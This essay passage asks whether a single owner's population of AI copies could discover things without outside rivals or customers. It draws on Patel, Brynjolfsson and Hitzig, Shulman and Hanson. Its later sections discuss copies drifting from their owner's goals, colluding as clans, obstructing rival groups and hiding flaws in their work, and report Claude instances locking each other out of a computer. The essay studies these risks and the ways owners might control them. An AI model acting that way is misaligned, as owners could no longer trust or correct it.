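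If one automated firm absorbed all the others, people could still refuse to buy its products, so it would still receive some outside criticism. But nobody else could offer them what the firm had failed to think of. If it wasted resources, no competitor would be left to take them over, so there would be no selection between firms. Shareholders would not be much help either, since Patel expects them to know roughly as little about the firm as they do now, while the AI copies running it know everything.

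A population of AI copies that had displaced human institutions would not even have customers to test what it produced. It would still have other tests, but each would miss something.

Proof checkers would still reject invalid proofs. But with no mathematicians to ask, the copies would have to judge for themselves which theorems were worth proving, and they would tend to agree with one another.

Physical experiments can test far more. Whether a compound kills a cancer cell doesn't depend on what the copies expect. But the copies would choose which experiments to do. If none of them suspected that a new refrigerant could damage the ozone layer, none would have a reason to check.

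Engineering tests check many assumptions at once, because a bridge can collapse through a fault that nobody thought to examine. They are less helpful in deciding between two designs that both work. Suppose one factory design uses 100 tonnes of copper and 50 units of electricity, and another uses 90 tonnes and 55 units. The second is better only if ten tonnes of copper are worth more than five units of electricity. No physical test can settle that, because the answer depends on what else the population could do with the copper and electricity.

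War harshly tests a whole society's technology and organisation, and it may come at a time the society did not choose, so the Soviet design bureaus had to take foreign aircraft seriously. A population without enemies could stage battles between its own members, but it would miss attacks that neither side thought of, as a chess program does when it plays itself.

An internal market could help with the factory designs by showing how much copper and electricity are worth to other projects. Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation* argues that computers cannot discover opportunity costs, the value of the best alternative given up, unless people supply their preferences. This seems too strong for a population with goals of its own. If copper would help it reach those goals faster in telescopes than in factories, using the copper in factories has a real opportunity cost. But every price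 in such a market depends on the same goals, so trading cannot show that a different goal would have been better.

The last test would be whether the population survived. Very little could be learned from it, because if the population failed, no competitor would be left to learn from the mistake.

How much these gaps matter depends on who the discoveries are for. A population that only wanted to prove theorems would lose nothing if it never invented the Walkman. But if it was meant to serve people, they would need to be able to refuse what it offered and, preferably, get something else from another supplier.

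### Would better planning be enough?

Erdil and Besiroglu discussed central planning in Patel's interview *AGI is still 30 years away*. They gave three reasons why AI might make it work better:

- **Communication:** people observe and think in the same place, but AI could collect information everywhere and analyse it centrally.
- **Intelligence:** a chief executive's brain is no bigger than a worker's, but a planning model could be thousands of times larger than the models that carry out its plans.
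- **Incentives:** markets give people reasons to do useful work, and AI workers may not need them.

Even so, Erdil guessed that central planning would probably not be the best arrangement, and said that nobody had thought the question through in much detail. Besiroglu pointed out that the economy would become more complex as the planner became more capable. Patel gave the example of Apple, which could perhaps use today's computers to plan the economy of the ancient city of Uruk, but not today's world economy.

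The planner may still be able to do the calculations as the economy grows more complex. Most products directly use only a few others, as Cottrell and Cockshott noted, so if the number of products rises a hundredfold, the useful part of the planner's table may grow only about a hundredfold, even though the number of possible pairs rises ten-thousandfold. New products are a harder problem, because the planner has no entry for a product until somebody thinks of it. In Lavoie's terms, the three reasons above concern computation or incentives, not discovery.

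A more formal argument has the same gap. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) model a headquarters and two local managers, such as the managers of two cafés. Each can put effort into things that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. They use the model to work out who should own the cafés if the aim is to get the most value from everyone's effort.

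Two numbers matter most. The first, λ, is how many times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when headquarters coordinates both cafés. The second, α, is the share of the value of that effort, without the benefit of coordination, that a manager could obtain alone if she owned her café. Apart from a part that is the same in both cases, her incentive to make an effort is proportional to

λ/6 if headquarters owns both cafés, and

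1/6 + α/2 if she owns hers.

Headquarters always has more incentive to make an effort when it is the owner. Central ownership is therefore certainly better if λ/6 is larger than 1/6 + α/2, or

λ > 1 + 3α.

If a manager could obtain a fifth of the value alone, coordination would have to make her effort more than 1.6 times as valuable.

This assumes that headquarters can use what the managers know. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show that a manager should own the café if she alone can know what her customers like. This is their version of Hayek's 1945 argument, which they think AI weakens by turning local knowledge into data that headquarters can read.

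AI can also help headquarters handle more cafés at once. With N cafés, of which headquarters can process only K, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés and α still at one fifth, λ must exceed 4.8 if headquarters can process 25 cafés, but only 1.2 if it can process all 100.

An early example is Mrs. Fields Cookies, which in the 1980s used a program at headquarters to tell its shops when to mix dough, which varieties to emphasise and when to give out free samples. Its co-founder said the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Such a system can make good use of known varieties, but it gives managers little freedom to try new ones.

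Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think local decisions may be better in periods of innovation and uncertainty, and that even AI agents may need some authority of their own when something unforeseen happens. They expect such cases to become a smaller share of the economy. But if an AI population's purpose is to discover things nobody has foreseen, such cases make up most of its work.

*The Future Worth Building Is Human* (2026), by the AI company Thinking Machines, takes the opposite side. It argues that central planning fails because what people such as chefs and shopkeepers know is local, hard to put into words and always changing, not because planners lack intelligence. It concludes that a single central AI would have the same trouble as a planning board, and that AI should be as varied as the people who use it. The company sells tools for customising models, so it has a commercial interest in this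 conclusion.

Thinking Machines' essay makes an exception for chess and mathematics, where AI can advance without people. Both allow a fixed goal to be stated and have no hidden facts. This description fits AlphaZero well, and also Levent Alpöge's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, which came four months after the essay. Medicine is harder because the goal may be clear while the facts are hidden in cells. But one owner can run the experiments to find those facts, so hidden facts alone do not require many separate AIs.

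The company also cites Toyota, which in 2014 brought expert craftsmen back to its automated production lines so that knowledge of the work would keep growing. The example supports keeping people close to the work, but it does not show that they need to work under separate owners, because Toyota is a single company.

### The danger of making copies into rivals

An owner worried about missing a discovery might give groups of copies separate budgets, memories and stakes in the result. Each group would then have reasons to hold on to an unpopular idea, but its goals might also come to differ from the owner's.

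*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) describes how a population of copies might stay united. The paper concerns emulations, which are software copies of human brains, but Shulman's talk *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* extended the argument to other intelligent software. Shulman uses "superorganism" for a group of related copies whose members will sacrifice themselves for their shared aims.

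A population of AI copies acting as one could run experiments that self-interested individuals would resist. It could educate a million copies by different methods, test them all, use the best as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. This would provide variation and severe selection even though all the copies have the same goals.

Long separation could still change the copies' goals, so Shulman proposes deleting each copy after a limited time and replacing it with a fresh copy of a tested original. If each copy had a one-in-a-thousand chance per week of acquiring a new loyalty, about 51 of 1,000 copies left alone for a year would acquire one. If the owner replaced every copy weekly, about one copy would have a new loyalty at any time.

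The economist Robin Hanson, who designed the market maker that pays copies to bet, argues in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs* that a group that gets this safety by keeping only one central version and making short-lived copies of it will innovate much less. Copies that have adapted to different tasks may not merge into a single mind that keeps all their skills.

Suppose a copy scores 70 on each of three tasks, and training it for one task raises its score there to 90 but lowers the other two to 60. A firm with three specialists can score 90 on every task, while a firm that allows only one version averages 70 whichever version it keeps. If Hanson is right, Patel's central model could not simply absorb everything its specialists had learned. Notes would preserve some of this knowledge, but not the know-how a copy could not put into words.

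Hanson also doubts that a mind's values sit in a small file that an owner can keep fixed while everything else adapts. Finding and removing differences in values could be expensive. He would rely on property, contracts and trade instead. A copy would agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to end when it could no longer pay for its computing. This might well restore the benefits of rivalry, but the population would then be a market of separate parties.

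Hanson's objection may apply less to AI models than to emulated people, who would start with a human concern for their own survival. An AI copy might not mind being deleted, but owners would have to check this, especially if they had trained the copies to compete.

Copies could also become too loyal to each other. In Hanson's *The Age of Em*, a company trains one emulated mind for a job and copies it a million times. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, describes an economy in which about 1,000 people are each copied, perhaps billions of times, and each person's copies form a clan that competes with the others. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson notes that modern institutions give up some of the cooperation that strong families offer because they gain more from flexibility and specialisation. He expects future organisations to be wary of clans of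 copies too, since copies have even stronger reasons than relatives to favour each other.

An owner could create such clans by accident. Suppose two groups of copies have separate memories, compete for computing, and review each other's work. A reviewer could then protect its own group's budget by rejecting a good idea from the other group. Oticon's project teams withheld knowledge for similar reasons, and Claude instances with incompatible tasks locked each other out of a computer. This rivalry could make the population worse at discovery even if neither group disliked its owner.

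The copies still need to differ in some ways. Hanson's *Help Me Imagine* considers what groups of copied people could learn from each other. People can easily apply a very similar group's results to their own lives, but they may learn nothing new from exact copies doing exactly the same things. An owner therefore has to make the groups different enough to learn from each other while keeping their aims the same.

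This is easiest if the groups compete only over methods and only for a while. The owner could give each group a fixed budget, compare their results with an outside test, and then end the contest. The winning method would go into the common record, and no group would keep its budget or its memory of having won. FunSearch works in much this way. It keeps programs in separate groups, called islands, but the programs have no stake in which island wins.

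If all the copies share a fault in judgment, such a contest would not correct it. The owner would have to change their weights to do that, and training copies on whatever won might also teach them to want to win. In the flag-capturing game, the researchers deliberately let selection by victory change what the players received points for, which was useful because they wanted the players to win. In a research contest, selection could also favour copies that hide flaws in their work or obstruct other groups.

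Testing the copies' loyalties after each round of training, as Shulman suggests, would reduce this danger if the tests were good enough. But even if methods could be perfectly separated from aims, the population would still have a single set of aims, which was Hayek's objection to an economy under one management. Independent customers could bring in other aims without dividing the copies, if those customers had their own money and could spend it elsewhere.
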